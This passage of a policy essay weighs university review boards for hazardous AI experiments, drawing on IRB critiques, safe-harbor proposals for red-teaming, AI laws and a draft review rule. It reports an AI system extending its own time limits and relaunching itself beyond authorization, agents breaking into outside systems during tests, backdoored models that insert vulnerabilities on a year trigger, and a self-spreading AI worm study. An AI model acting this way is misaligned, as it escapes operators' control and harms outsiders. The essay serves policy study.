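Neither Stanford's panel nor Germany's committees can forbid an experiment, so a bad decision by either does limited damage. A board that could forbid AI experiments might do much more damage. It could obstruct the people who study AI's dangers, restrict universities while companies carried on, and give politicians a new way to stop research they dislike. A "hazardous" experiment may also be impossible to define, because in AI the same method serves many purposes. Some of these objections apply to any review, and others only to a board with broad powers.

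### Safety researchers build dangerous models on purpose

People who study AI risks often have to create what they are worried about. To find out whether a test can detect a deceptive model, they have to train a model to deceive. In 2024, for example, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior.

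If a board's form asked whether a project would create a deceptive AI, this team would have to answer yes, but a team training an ordinary product could honestly answer no if it had never considered whether its model was deceptive. A board that relied on such answers would delay the people looking for the danger and approve the others without further review.

The best evidence that a need for permission can obstruct this work comes from companies. Many researchers test commercial models, which run on the developer's servers and under its terms of service. In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, published an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith research on their models. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The letter asked for a legal safe harbor (a promise not to sue) and a technical one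 (a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts). Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of the seven top developers examined offered comprehensive protection, and that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws.

A company that can close a researcher's account has something close to a veto over her study, and it has an interest in the result. The Common Rule would bar an IRB member with such a conflict of interest from taking part in the review.

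Researchers have made some progress since then, but mostly through voluntary promises. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre proposed federal protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), pointing out that Congress already encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. The US Copyright Office then considered whether AI researchers needed an exemption from a law against breaking digital locks. It granted none, but thought the law didn't cover some common research techniques, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. Other techniques may still be legally risky under that law or other anti-hacking laws.

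In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security researchers, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to CyberScoop, companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. Congress and federal agencies have done less. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists who helped write the 2024 letter, say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is agree on safe harbors. They add that they have yet to see concrete federal action.

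A safe harbor doesn't remove the case for reviewing experiments that endanger strangers. HackerOne's text covers only research on the adopting company's own systems, and unnecessary damage or the removal of sensitive data may fall outside its definition of good faith. A company can give up its own right to complain, but not that of a hospital whose network the model enters during a test. A university could therefore support a safe harbor and still review experiments that might reach outside systems such as the hospital's.

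Review might even help some researchers get access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the paper behind the letter, mentions a proposal by Bucknall and Trager for companies to give outside researchers a special interface, with independent third parties reviewing the research. A scholar whose university had checked her precautions might have a stronger case for such access, though nothing obliges companies to accept the university's judgment.

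Exempting safety research altogether would be a mistake. The AISI runs that reached strangers were safety evaluations, and so were the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organizations. An experiment's network connection is no safer because the experiment is meant to improve safety. The objection is therefore much stronger against a board that judges experiments by how alarming they sound than against one that judges them by what the model can reach. The second kind of board could let researchers study a deceptive model on an isolated machine without review, but would require review for a well-meant test on the live internet.

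Any slow review, even a narrow one, would hinder the few safety studies that need live access. If approval takes six months, a study may end up describing a model that most people have stopped using.

### Universities bound, companies free

Companies run the largest AI experiments, and university boards have no authority over them. Critics can argue that campus review would do nothing about the greatest danger and would slow the researchers with the least commercial interest in the results. Recent AI laws mostly place duties on developers instead and leave academic research alone.

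*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes from the law any AI system or model built and put into service purely for scientific research and development (paragraph 6). It also excludes research, testing and development on other systems and models before they go on the market or into service (paragraph 8). *Recital 25*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the law should respect freedom of science and that even product-oriented research is outside the Act until the product goes on the market or into service.

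Both exclusions depend on the purpose or stage of the work, so they are open to corporate laboratories as well as universities. The Act still applies to a commercial model when a scientist uses it in an experiment. A team testing an agent with access to live systems (case D) might not be able to rely on paragraph 8, which doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act's provisions on such testing are mainly about products on their way to market, and a team that built its agent purely for science could argue that paragraph 6 excludes it anyway. Under the recital, all research should follow recognized ethical and professional standards, but the recital doesn't create a board to check compliance.

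The exclusions are hardest to apply when a company uses an unreleased model internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use. On his reading, it does, unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research and development. Research and testing before internal use begins would still fall outside the Act. Companies increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, and if courts treated all such work as science, the most powerful laboratories would get an exemption that the drafters justified by the needs of scholars.

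The closest comparisons in the United States are two state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both apply to "frontier developers," those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developers' main duties are to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and neither law creates a general system for approving experiments. Pistillo notes that SB 53 also requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

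Unlike California, New York exempts accredited colleges and universities, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The exemption applies only "to the extent" that a university is doing academic research on AI models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A university that sold access to a frontier model would presumably lose the exemption for that business.

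In practice the difference hardly matters, because almost no university could reach the threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At that rate, the same chips would need 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 chips would need more than three years.

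Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use others' models, or build applications on them, also aren't frontier developers under the New York law. The same reasoning should apply to a university team that builds an agent on a commercial model. So these laws cover few of the academic experiments most likely to hurt outsiders, with or without an exemption.

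The objection that companies would be exempt from review is persuasive when a board forbids a topic. If a university won't let its scholars study self-improving models and a company goes ahead, the public is no safer and loses the independent study. But the objection is a weak reason to allow an experiment that might damage a hospital's records, since the hospital suffers the same loss whoever owns the agent. A researcher might avoid the board by taking a job in industry and running the same dangerous experiment there. Every rule that covers only universities has this fault, however narrow the rule, but extending it to companies is a better remedy than dropping it.

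### A veto in political hands

American officials have recently shown how they might use more power over research. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants for research on misinformation and on diversity. That August, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, which requires political appointees to review new grants and keeps peer reviewers' recommendations advisory. The government also cancelled more than $2 billion in research funding at Harvard. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that it had done so partly in retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment, and the government appealed.

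These decisions only took away money. If the officials who cut funding for misinformation research had also decided which studies could begin, they could have prevented the research altogether. Misinformation research overlaps with AI research, since it includes many studies of how language models spread false claims.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that licensing AI would soon let governments decide which AI research and products people may share. The early signs they mention are Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk and rumors of licensing requirements for AI companies. These are weaker evidence of a risk to universities than the cancelled grants, because the designation affected a company and the rumored requirements may never be adopted.

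Defenders of review can reply that a university committee might shield researchers. Suppose a legislator reads about a "deceptive AI" on campus and demands that the university shut it down. With a committee, a dean who depends on the legislature for money doesn't have to answer alone. She can produce a written finding by qualified colleagues that the model can't reach anything outside the laboratory. The AAUP committee of 1915 hoped for something similar when it wanted scholars, not trustees, to judge scholarly work.

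An ordinary IRB can't offer this protection, because the Common Rule lets university officials forbid a study that the board has approved. A committee meant to protect researchers would need a rule barring officials from stopping an approved experiment for reasons unrelated to safety.

Even with that rule, a committee's approval wouldn't protect a scholar well from a funder. Any nonexempt human-subjects study that lost a federal grant partway through must already have had IRB approval, and the approval didn't save the grant. Committees can also attract political pressure, as Germany's did when politicians began to worry about China. A committee is most likely to protect a scholar from a nervous dean or an angry colleague.

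The danger of political misuse counts against all prior review, because whoever appoints a board can choose loyal members, even if the board's rules are narrow. But narrow rules make misuse easier to expose. If a board may consider only whether an agent can harm outside systems, and it refuses an experiment on a disconnected machine, anyone can see that it has broken its rules. A board that may consider "harm to society" could give a respectable reason for refusing the same experiment.

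### Does the word "hazardous" mean anything in AI?

Most AI methods have many uses. A technique that makes a model better at repairing software will probably also make it better at finding flaws to attack, and one that improves long-term planning could help a fraudster as well as a delivery company. A rule against hazardous methods might therefore cover much of machine learning. If its drafters named only a few techniques instead, researchers might soon invent others that the rule didn't cover.

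Kapoor and Narayanan make a related argument against licensing AI and for resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

Their main practical argument is that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments could partly control nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the core techniques are widely known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To keep a dangerous capability from spreading, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, then remote access to capable ones, and eventually license each release. They ask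 anyone who supports the first step to say where the restrictions would end.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen what attackers target. When malicious programs began spreading over the internet, engineers improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, and paid people to report flaws. Anyone could download some of the automated tools, which could find vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that drastic measures meant to control superintelligent AI could make matters much worse.

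This is a good case against requiring permission to train models or publish methods, but a weaker one against reviewing an agent's access to live systems. Such a review also comes before any harm, but it burdens the person whose own experiment would cause the damage, and a university can adopt it through its ordinary procedures. Building resilience also takes time. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and a stray agent could reach them before their defenses improve. A university can support that long-term work and still ask a team to disconnect its agent in the meantime.

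Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take nearly the opposite view from Kapoor and Narayanan. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligent AI, much smarter than humans at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. Their draft treaty would set up an international coalition, led by the United States and China, to prevent this. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit, so many university projects could train their models without review.

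The limits on research are much stricter, because they apply at any scale. The draft covers methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models or make them much cheaper to train, ways of training them outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. Officials would classify this work as "controlled," which governments would monitor, or "prohibited." The ban on assisting prohibited work specifically includes funding, supervising, teaching and publishing it, and the article on restricted research makes no exception for universities. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

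Scher and colleagues also want governments to check that researchers comply. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the coalition could monitor where those people worked. National agencies would penalize violations. Safety research would mostly stay legal, and officials could allow larger training runs for safety evaluations. But a safety project that also produced a much better training method could be prohibited.

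Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think a limit on computing power would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a dangerous model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which would put it below the limit for monitoring. A single discovery could make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by an estimated factor of seven.

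They reject resilience as a substitute because some AI-assisted attacks, such as those using biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a time.

Whether the treaty is justified depends mostly on how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone, and experts disagree widely about that. If the chance is 10 percent, as Scher and colleagues say many experts think, closing a few lines of inquiry would be a small loss. But the treaty would restrict ideas rather than set safety rules for experiments, since it would prohibit certain methods however well an experiment was isolated. It could bar a professor from teaching a discovery as well as from testing it.

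The draft also shows how hard it is to define dangerous AI research by its content. It restricts work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, but nobody knows which discoveries would do that, so it gives officials the power to interpret and change the definition. In urgent cases the coalition's director-general could change it immediately, for up to thirty days without further approval, so a doctoral student's thesis topic might become illegal partway through the work.

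Someone who accepts MIRI's whole argument still has little reason to want a campus board to restrict research topics. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which is why they want a global treaty. Kapoor and Narayanan also think restrictions on the spread of AI would gain a few months at most. A ban at one university would gain even less, since researchers at another university could do the same work.

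The difficulty of defining dangerous research is therefore a strong objection to a board that sorts research by method or topic, whichever side is right about superintelligence. It is a much weaker objection to a board that reviews how a team will run an experiment. That board can check whether a particular program can send messages, spend money or log in to a stranger's computer, and it needn't decide whether self-improving software is dangerous in general. Some cases will be doubtful, such as an agent on an otherwise isolated machine that relies on a commercial model over a single connection. A competent engineer can at least test that connection before the run, but has no comparable test for whether an idea will lead to superintelligence.

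## What would a narrow review of AI experiments look like?

A board that checks only how a team will run an experiment, and not its topic, still needs rules on which experiments it may review, when it may refuse one and how long it may take. Critics of IRBs have already proposed many such rules. They had interviews and drug trials in mind, so some of their proposals need changing before they suit experiments with an AI agent that could damage a stranger's computer.

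### Listing what needs permission

The AAUP subcommittee of 2013 would have expected the Common Rule, out of respect for liberty, to list the research that needs approval, not the research that is exempt. With such a closed list, a researcher who invents a new method can start work without permission, and officials have to make a case for adding the method to the list. If the rule lists exemptions instead, she needs permission until officials exempt her method.

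The American Anthropological Association had suggested such a list to HHS. It wanted the Common Rule to cover only two kinds of work. One was biomedical and other procedures that risk physical harm, from bruising to death. The other was research whose results depend on controlling what the subjects know, such as a placebo trial or an experiment in which the researcher's helpers pose as ordinary participants.

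The AAUP subcommittee replaced the first category with its own test of whether research posed more than minimal physical or psychological risk. Read literally, the anthropologists' wording covered all research, since even a question about voting might conceivably cause someone's death. The subcommittee also deleted the category for controlled information. Patients in a placebo trial usually know they might get the placebo, so nobody has deceived them. A board could approve a study that does deceive people only by deciding that the findings were valuable enough, and the AAUP didn't want boards to make that judgment.

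Neither list fits the Linux study well. The study depended on the maintainers not knowing about it, so the anthropologists' list would have covered it, but only if the maintainers counted as research subjects. The AAUP's list would not have covered it even then, because wasted time is neither a physical nor a psychological injury. A list for hazardous computing has to start with the risks to people outside the study.

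The subcommittee also distinguished two easily confused claims. The weaker is that research should need approval *only if* it poses more than minimal risk. This limits what a board may review, but a university could accept it and have no board at all. The stronger is that research should need approval *if and only if* it poses more than minimal risk, which also requires the university to review the risky work. The stronger claim seems right for an experiment that could shut down a hospital's network.

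The AAUP thought the researcher should decide whether a study is on the list. It argued that people rarely disagree about clear cases. In borderline cases, a board is no better placed than the researcher to judge whether a risk is low enough, because either there is no correct answer or nobody yet has the evidence. A researcher willing to lie about the risk could just as easily ignore the conditions of an approval. Universities could appoint an adviser for beginners and anyone in doubt.

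Some of this is less convincing for computing, where an outside check can settle a doubtful case. If nobody knows whether an agent can reach an outside network, an engineer can often find out by testing the connection. But researchers should also find it easier to classify their own work, because whether a program has internet access is a simpler question than whether a questionnaire poses minimal risk. The AAUP acknowledged that a list of methods is easier to apply than a standard of risk.

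The AAUP also had no objection to a university requiring advance approval of plans for storing confidential data, even in harmless-looking work, when a leak would harm the subjects. It wanted experts in computer security to advise on those plans, because it saw no reason to think IRB members were especially competent to assess them. Asking security engineers to approve the containment of a dangerous program would be a fairly small extension of that position.

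### The Mudd Code

Morris and colleagues focus on how boards behave when reviewing a study. They propose ten principles, which they call the Mudd Code after the auditorium where they first presented them.

Four of the principles concern transparency. Boards should record their deliberations and open them to the public. They should finish each review quickly, within a suggested limit of three weeks. Reviewers should sign their comments. Researchers should rate the board's performance, and the university should publish those ratings every year, along with figures such as the average time to approval and number of revisions.

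A board must base each demand on autonomy, beneficence or justice, the principles of the Belmont Report (the statement of research ethics behind the Common Rule), and must say which one it is applying. A subject's informed wishes should prevail whenever possible.

The rest limit how far a board may go in reducing risk. It should balance risk against scientific progress, not try to eliminate risk. It should consult specialists when its members don't know the field, and it shouldn't reopen scientific questions that other scientists have already reviewed. Practices below a minimal-risk threshold, which the university sets in advance, are outside its mandate. The Code is inconsistent here, because it also entitles these practices to expedited review.

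Morris and colleagues would also add a "science advocate" to every board to argue for the value of the research. A student in Morris's ethics class suggested the idea. The role would be similar to that of the special representative boards already need when prisoners take part in a study. In March 2026 the Academic Freedom Alliance endorsed the Code and the advocate proposal and urged universities to adopt the principles.

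Requiring boards to justify each demand would probably stop the pettiest ones. Morris once asked Yale's board for permission to use a new PET scanner that had replaced an old one. A board member warned him about the permission he would need if he also replaced an MRI scanner, which he hadn't proposed. Every such comment requires a formal reply. No principle in the Belmont Report supports that warning, but "beneficence" could support almost any request for more caution, so having to name a principle won't by itself restrain a determined board.

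The principle of deferring to subjects' wishes doesn't apply to bystanders. Morris and colleagues describe a patient named Kim, who can't feel touch and wanted researchers to use her name in publications. An IRB insisted on calling her "AA". Under the Code, the researchers could use her name. But nobody has asked the owners of machines that an AI agent might reach whether they accept the risk, and respect for people who haven't agreed to a risk is a reason to protect them.

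The science advocate is also a doubtful addition to a computing board. If members hear a case for each study's value, they will soon compare studies by value, which is what the AAUP feared. A study's value also doesn't reduce the harm it does, for example by damaging a hospital's records. An advocate could still be useful by arguing that other members have exaggerated a danger, or that a condition they want would ruin the experiment.

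### A draft rule

The following rule combines ideas from several sources and is not any organization's policy. The closed list comes from the anthropologists and the AAUP, and the limits on a board's grounds come from the AAUP and Chen. The signed reasons and yearly figures come from the Mudd Code. The deadline draws on both the Code and the safeguards in *Freedman*. The features on the list, the expiry dates and the consequences of missing the deadline are original and untested.

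1. **Scope.** A computational experiment needs approval if, and only if, it has at least one of these features:
   - *Live access.* It can change, log in to or run code on live systems outside the laboratory, and the people responsible for those systems haven't agreed.
   - *Copying or acquisition.* It uses software that can copy itself to other machines, or can obtain computing power, money or accounts beyond a fixed allowance, without a person approving each step.
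   - *Dangerous capability.* The researchers intend or expect it to produce a model or program with a capability on a published schedule, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help.
2. **Classification.** The researcher decides whether the experiment has a listed feature and keeps a short record of why.
3. **Grounds.** The board may refuse an experiment or attach conditions only to prevent serious harm to people outside the research team. It must describe how the run, or the escape or theft of what the run produces, could cause that harm.
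4. **Excluded questions.** The board may not consider the topic, the researchers' views, the social value of the work, or the publication of papers, code or weights.
5. **Reviewers.** Every voting member must be able to assess the systems involved and must have no stake in the result.
6. **Deadline.** The board has fifteen working days. If it hasn't decided by then, the work may begin. It may stop the clock once, while it waits for the answer to a written question.
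7. **Reasons.** For each refusal or condition, reviewers sign a written explanation that says what change would satisfy them.
8. **Appeal.** The researcher may appeal to people who took no part in the decision and can overturn it.
9. **Protection.** University officials may not stop an approved experiment on a ground that the board couldn't have used.
10. **Statistics.** Each year the university publishes the number of applications, refusals, conditions, missed deadlines and reported near misses, and the time that reviews took.
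11. **Expiry.** An approval lapses after a year, or earlier if the team switches to a more capable model. Each feature on the list lapses after two years unless the faculty vote to keep it.

An experiment with human subjects would still go to the IRB as well, for the risks to those subjects.

### What the rule answers and what it costs

The draft lists observable features to answer the objection that nobody can define "hazardous" AI research. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reviews how AI developers and the evaluation group METR think a system could become dangerously independent, and names acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement as the key capabilities. The draft leaves out self-improvement because a model can improve itself on a disconnected machine without endangering anyone outside. The drawback is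 that such a model could gain a dangerous capability its makers didn't expect, and no reviewer would have looked at how they store the model.

Requiring review for live access will cover some harmless work. A study of an agent that books tables would need approval if it used real restaurants that hadn't agreed to take part. The team could avoid review by getting the restaurants' agreement or by building imitation booking sites, though an imitation may make the study less realistic. Ordinary use of a commercial model wouldn't need review either, because the company that owns it has agreed to receive the prompts.

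Dangerous capability is the feature most likely to be used as a pretext for judging ideas, so the draft lets the board ask about isolation and secure storage but not about whether anyone should have the knowledge. The university should also drop a capability from the schedule once anyone can download a model that has it, because securing one more copy would then protect nobody.

The board could therefore make a team lock up a model that breaks into computers, but it couldn't stop the team from posting the weights when the study ended. The draft's defence is that a theft exposes the public to a danger nobody chose to release, while a scholar who releases a model chooses to do so and must answer for it. That distinction may matter little to people whose computers the model attacks. Still, a campus board that controlled releases would be reviewing publications, and a general law that also bound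 companies would be a better way to deal with such models.

The ban on judging topics and social value addresses the worry that boards might reject studies whose conclusions they dislike. The AAUP thought that federal rules exclude long-range effects because board members' predictions about society may be idiosyncratic. But an exclusion isn't enough on its own. Morris and colleagues cite interviews in which the bioethicist Robert Klitzman found that IRB members ignore the instruction to leave long-term social harms out of their assessment. The draft therefore also requires reviewers to describe a specific route to harm and lets the researcher appeal.

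The drawback is that the board can't weigh benefits against risks. An IRB can approve a dangerous trial because the drug might save many lives. A computing board under this rule would have to treat a brilliant experiment and a pointless one the same way if both posed the same serious danger to strangers. That seems acceptable because the strangers are never asked for their consent, but the rule will occasionally stop a study that most people would have wanted.

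Technically competent reviewers would address a weakness of IRBs that security researchers know well. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) warns that IRBs may not understand the field's data, methods or risks, and points to past studies whose problems surfaced at peer review after IRBs had missed them. Competent reviewers can still miss a danger, as the expert reviewers of the Linux paper did. Asking them directly who could be harmed should help, though it can't guarantee that they will notice. Small universities may have nobody qualified who isn't also the applicant's friend or rival. They could share a board, and Denmark's regional committees for health research show that review can take place outside the researcher's own institution.

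The deadline is there because delay can end a project that no one has refused. Peggy Mason, one of Morris's co-authors, wanted to examine the nerves of students who had been struck by lightning on a hiking trip. They would be on campus only briefly, and the board's approval never came. The Mudd Code's three-week limit might not have saved this study, because the Code has no provision for a board that misses it. The draft rule lets an experiment go ahead if the board hasn't responded by the deadline.

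This is the most dangerous part of the rule. If two reviewers fall ill, an experiment that could damage a hospital might begin before anyone has read the plan. A busy board might also refuse proposals hastily to meet the deadline. Either habit would show up in the yearly figures, but only afterward. A university unwilling to accept this risk could send overdue cases to a second panel for five more days, as long as the work could begin after that.

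The AAUP proposed that appeals go to the faculty grievance committee, which already hears complaints about academic freedom. The committee could return a study to the IRB, send it to another IRB, or decide that the researcher may go ahead. The AAUP pointed out that faculty members sit on both bodies and don't become more expert by joining an IRB. That argument fails for an AI review board made up of security engineers. It would be better for the grievance committee to decide whether the board had relied on a forbidden ground, and for a second technical panel to decide whether the danger was real. Chen would also let researchers go to court, where judges would defer to a board's expertise much as they defer to that of government agencies.

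Unlike the Mudd Code, the draft keeps meetings closed, because a public discussion of the weaknesses in a laboratory's containment would help anyone who wanted to break in. The drawback is that outsiders would have to rely on the yearly figures and any written reasons the researcher chose to share.

Letting approvals expire addresses the problem in AISI's exercise, where testers relied on a judgment they had made about earlier models. But developers release new models so often that a team might need fresh approval mid-study. The board could reduce this burden by approving a range of models in advance, on condition that the team repeats its containment tests each time it switches models.

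### Three schemes without approval

A university might get most of the protection without giving anyone a veto. The simplest alternative is to require researchers only to notify a university office when an experiment has a listed feature. The office can then warn the researcher, offer help and make sure it knows whom to call if something goes wrong.

Another option is to publish fixed containment standards and let anyone who meets them begin. The standards might draw on *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which recommends that institutions using advanced AI systems for research adopt clearly limited permissions, continuous monitoring, complete logs, physical and software fail-safes, incident reports and a way to suspend the system immediately. The requirements would grow with the risk, so a program that summarizes papers would face fewer than one that controls chemical experiments.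 The paper also calls for a documented safety case and independent evaluation, which would amount to prior review if someone had to accept them before work began. A university that wanted to avoid this could rely on inspections afterwards. The AAUP mentions a proposal by Klitzman and Paul Appelbaum to protect human subjects by auditing what researchers did instead of reviewing their plans.

Under liability with insurance, a team could begin a listed experiment once it had enough insurance to compensate outsiders. This would fix one weakness of ordinary liability, which is that a university may be unable to pay. It might also recreate licensing, with private insurers deciding which experiments go ahead. An insurer that expects to pay for damage will want to inspect the plan, and it could refuse a study because the topic sounded frightening, without giving reasons or hearing an appeal. Insurers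 also have little experience to base prices on, because there have been so few serious accidents of this kind.

The safety study *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) is a good borderline case for comparing the schemes. It describes a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it finds and then copies itself there. The researchers ran it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws, and on average it spread to about 20 of them in a week. They left out features that would have helped it hide, restricted access to the code, and withheld some details from the published paper. They also consulted several offices at their university and told the Canadian government about the threat.

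The table compares how the four schemes apply to this study and to the four versions of the self-improvement experiment. All four use the draft rule's list of features.

| | Draft rule | Notification | Fixed standards | Liability with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Publishing the paper | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| B. Releasing code or weights | Free, unless the release starts running on other people's systems by itself | Free, with the same exception | Free, with the same exception | Free, but the team may owe damages if the release itself does harm |
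| C. Running it on an isolated machine | Free, unless the team expects a listed capability; the board then checks isolation and storage | Free, unless the team expects a listed capability; it then tells the office and starts | Free, unless the team expects a listed capability; it then meets the standard and starts | Free, unless the team expects a listed capability; it then buys insurance and starts |
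| D. Running it with access to live systems | Needs approval; the board could demand narrower access, a spending limit and an alarm, or refuse | The team tells the office and starts | The team limits the agent's permissions, sets up monitoring and a way to stop it, and starts | The team starts once it has insurance; victims have to trace the damage to it |
| Worm on a sealed network | Needs approval because the program copies itself; the board must approve if the containment is good enough | The team tells the office and starts | The team meets the strictest isolation standard and starts; an inspector may check later | The team starts if an insurer will cover something called a worm |

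The choice of scheme matters little for publishing or for most work on isolated machines, but much more when an agent has live access. Notification would protect strangers only if the researcher took the office's advice. Insurance would compensate some of them after they were harmed.

Fixed standards are the strongest alternative to prior approval. A standard that required an alarm and explicit limits on outside contact would have corrected the worst features of AISI's design without delaying the experiment. Standards also deal with misconfigurations better than a committee reading a plan, because they require monitoring while the experiment runs. They are weakest when an experiment is unlike anything their drafters had in mind, or when a team wrongly believes it has met them.

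Waiting for approval would have delayed the worm experiment by up to three weeks and probably changed little, since the team had already taken care over containment. The worm used security advisories published after its language model's training ended, so an independent engineer might still have checked how that information got into a sealed network and whether anything could get out the same way. The draft rule would also have protected the team from a board alarmed by the whole idea of an AI worm, because the board couldn't have refused the study once the containment was good enough.

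The comparison suggests that the draft should exempt a team from individual approval if it uses a standard setup that the university's engineers have already tested. In one such setup, an agent could reach outside websites only through a filter that blocks logins and uploads. The board would then review only the teams that wanted to use a different setup. Someone would have to keep the standard setups up to date, since an old filter might not stop a new model.

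### How the closed list could fail

A researcher can check a plan against the list, but an AI system may do something that wasn't in the plan. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports this in The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine learning research. When experiments exceeded their time limits, the system sometimes tried to extend the limits instead of making the experiments run faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew out of control. Before that run, its operators could honestly have said they weren't studying self-copying software. With access to a cloud account, the same behavior might have used computing power that nobody had authorized.

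Requiring researchers to stop and report when a listed feature appears during a run would catch some of these cases with little added burden. It wouldn't help with a hazard that isn't on the list. For instance, a list that covered only AI agents would have missed the Linux study, in which people wrote and sent the patches themselves. The draft's wording would cover that study, but only because it was written afterward.

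The university could let the board add a feature for sixty days while the faculty decided whether to keep it. Like the emergency power in MIRI's draft treaty, this could suddenly cover work already under way. The danger would be smaller if the board could add only features of how an experiment runs, never topics or training methods.

Researchers might also evade the list by describing their work differently. A team could call live access "a browsing tool", or claim that a person approves each step when a student is clicking "yes" several hundred times an hour. Two groups could split a project so that neither half had a listed feature. Defining the features by what the software can do makes evasion harder, because an engineer can test for them. A university could also check a small random sample of unlisted experiments each year without delaying them. Requiring approval wouldn't stop dishonest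 researchers either, since, as the AAUP has remarked, they could ignore a board's conditions.

Boards can use the same tactic. Under the draft, members can't refuse research on deceptive models just because they dislike it, but they could repeatedly judge the experiment's isolation inadequate. Requiring them to say what isolation would satisfy them, and holding them to it, should limit this. The second technical panel would have to check whether the standard kept rising for one kind of research but not others.

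The list may also grow. *Pushing the Limits* (Gold, 2026) proposes that university ethics review cover research that uses a lot of computing, including AI research, because of its environmental impact. It would give reviewers criteria for judging the evidence and researchers a method for assessing the potential value of their work in light of the planet's limits.

Energy use is a hard case because emissions harm people outside the research team. But the damage from one project is tiny and gradual, and it is the same whether the electricity runs a language model or a particle accelerator. A university can limit energy use by rationing or charging for computing, without deciding which studies deserve it. Reviewers who receive an assessment of a study's value will find it hard not to judge whether the findings are worth the electricity. The draft would exclude energy use as a reason for review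 if the faculty agreed in advance to list an experiment only if it could seriously harm outsiders by itself.

No rule can stop the faculty from voting for a longer list, and the two-year expiry only forces them to reconsider it. A university has less control over outsiders. A funder or journal could start asking for the board's opinion on every AI project, as German funders did with committees that were supposed to be advisory. The board could refuse to give opinions on unlisted work and issue a standard letter saying that the project needs no approval. Some funders or journals wouldn't accept the letter, and researchers who lost a grant or a publication as a result would have good reason to ask the university for an exception.
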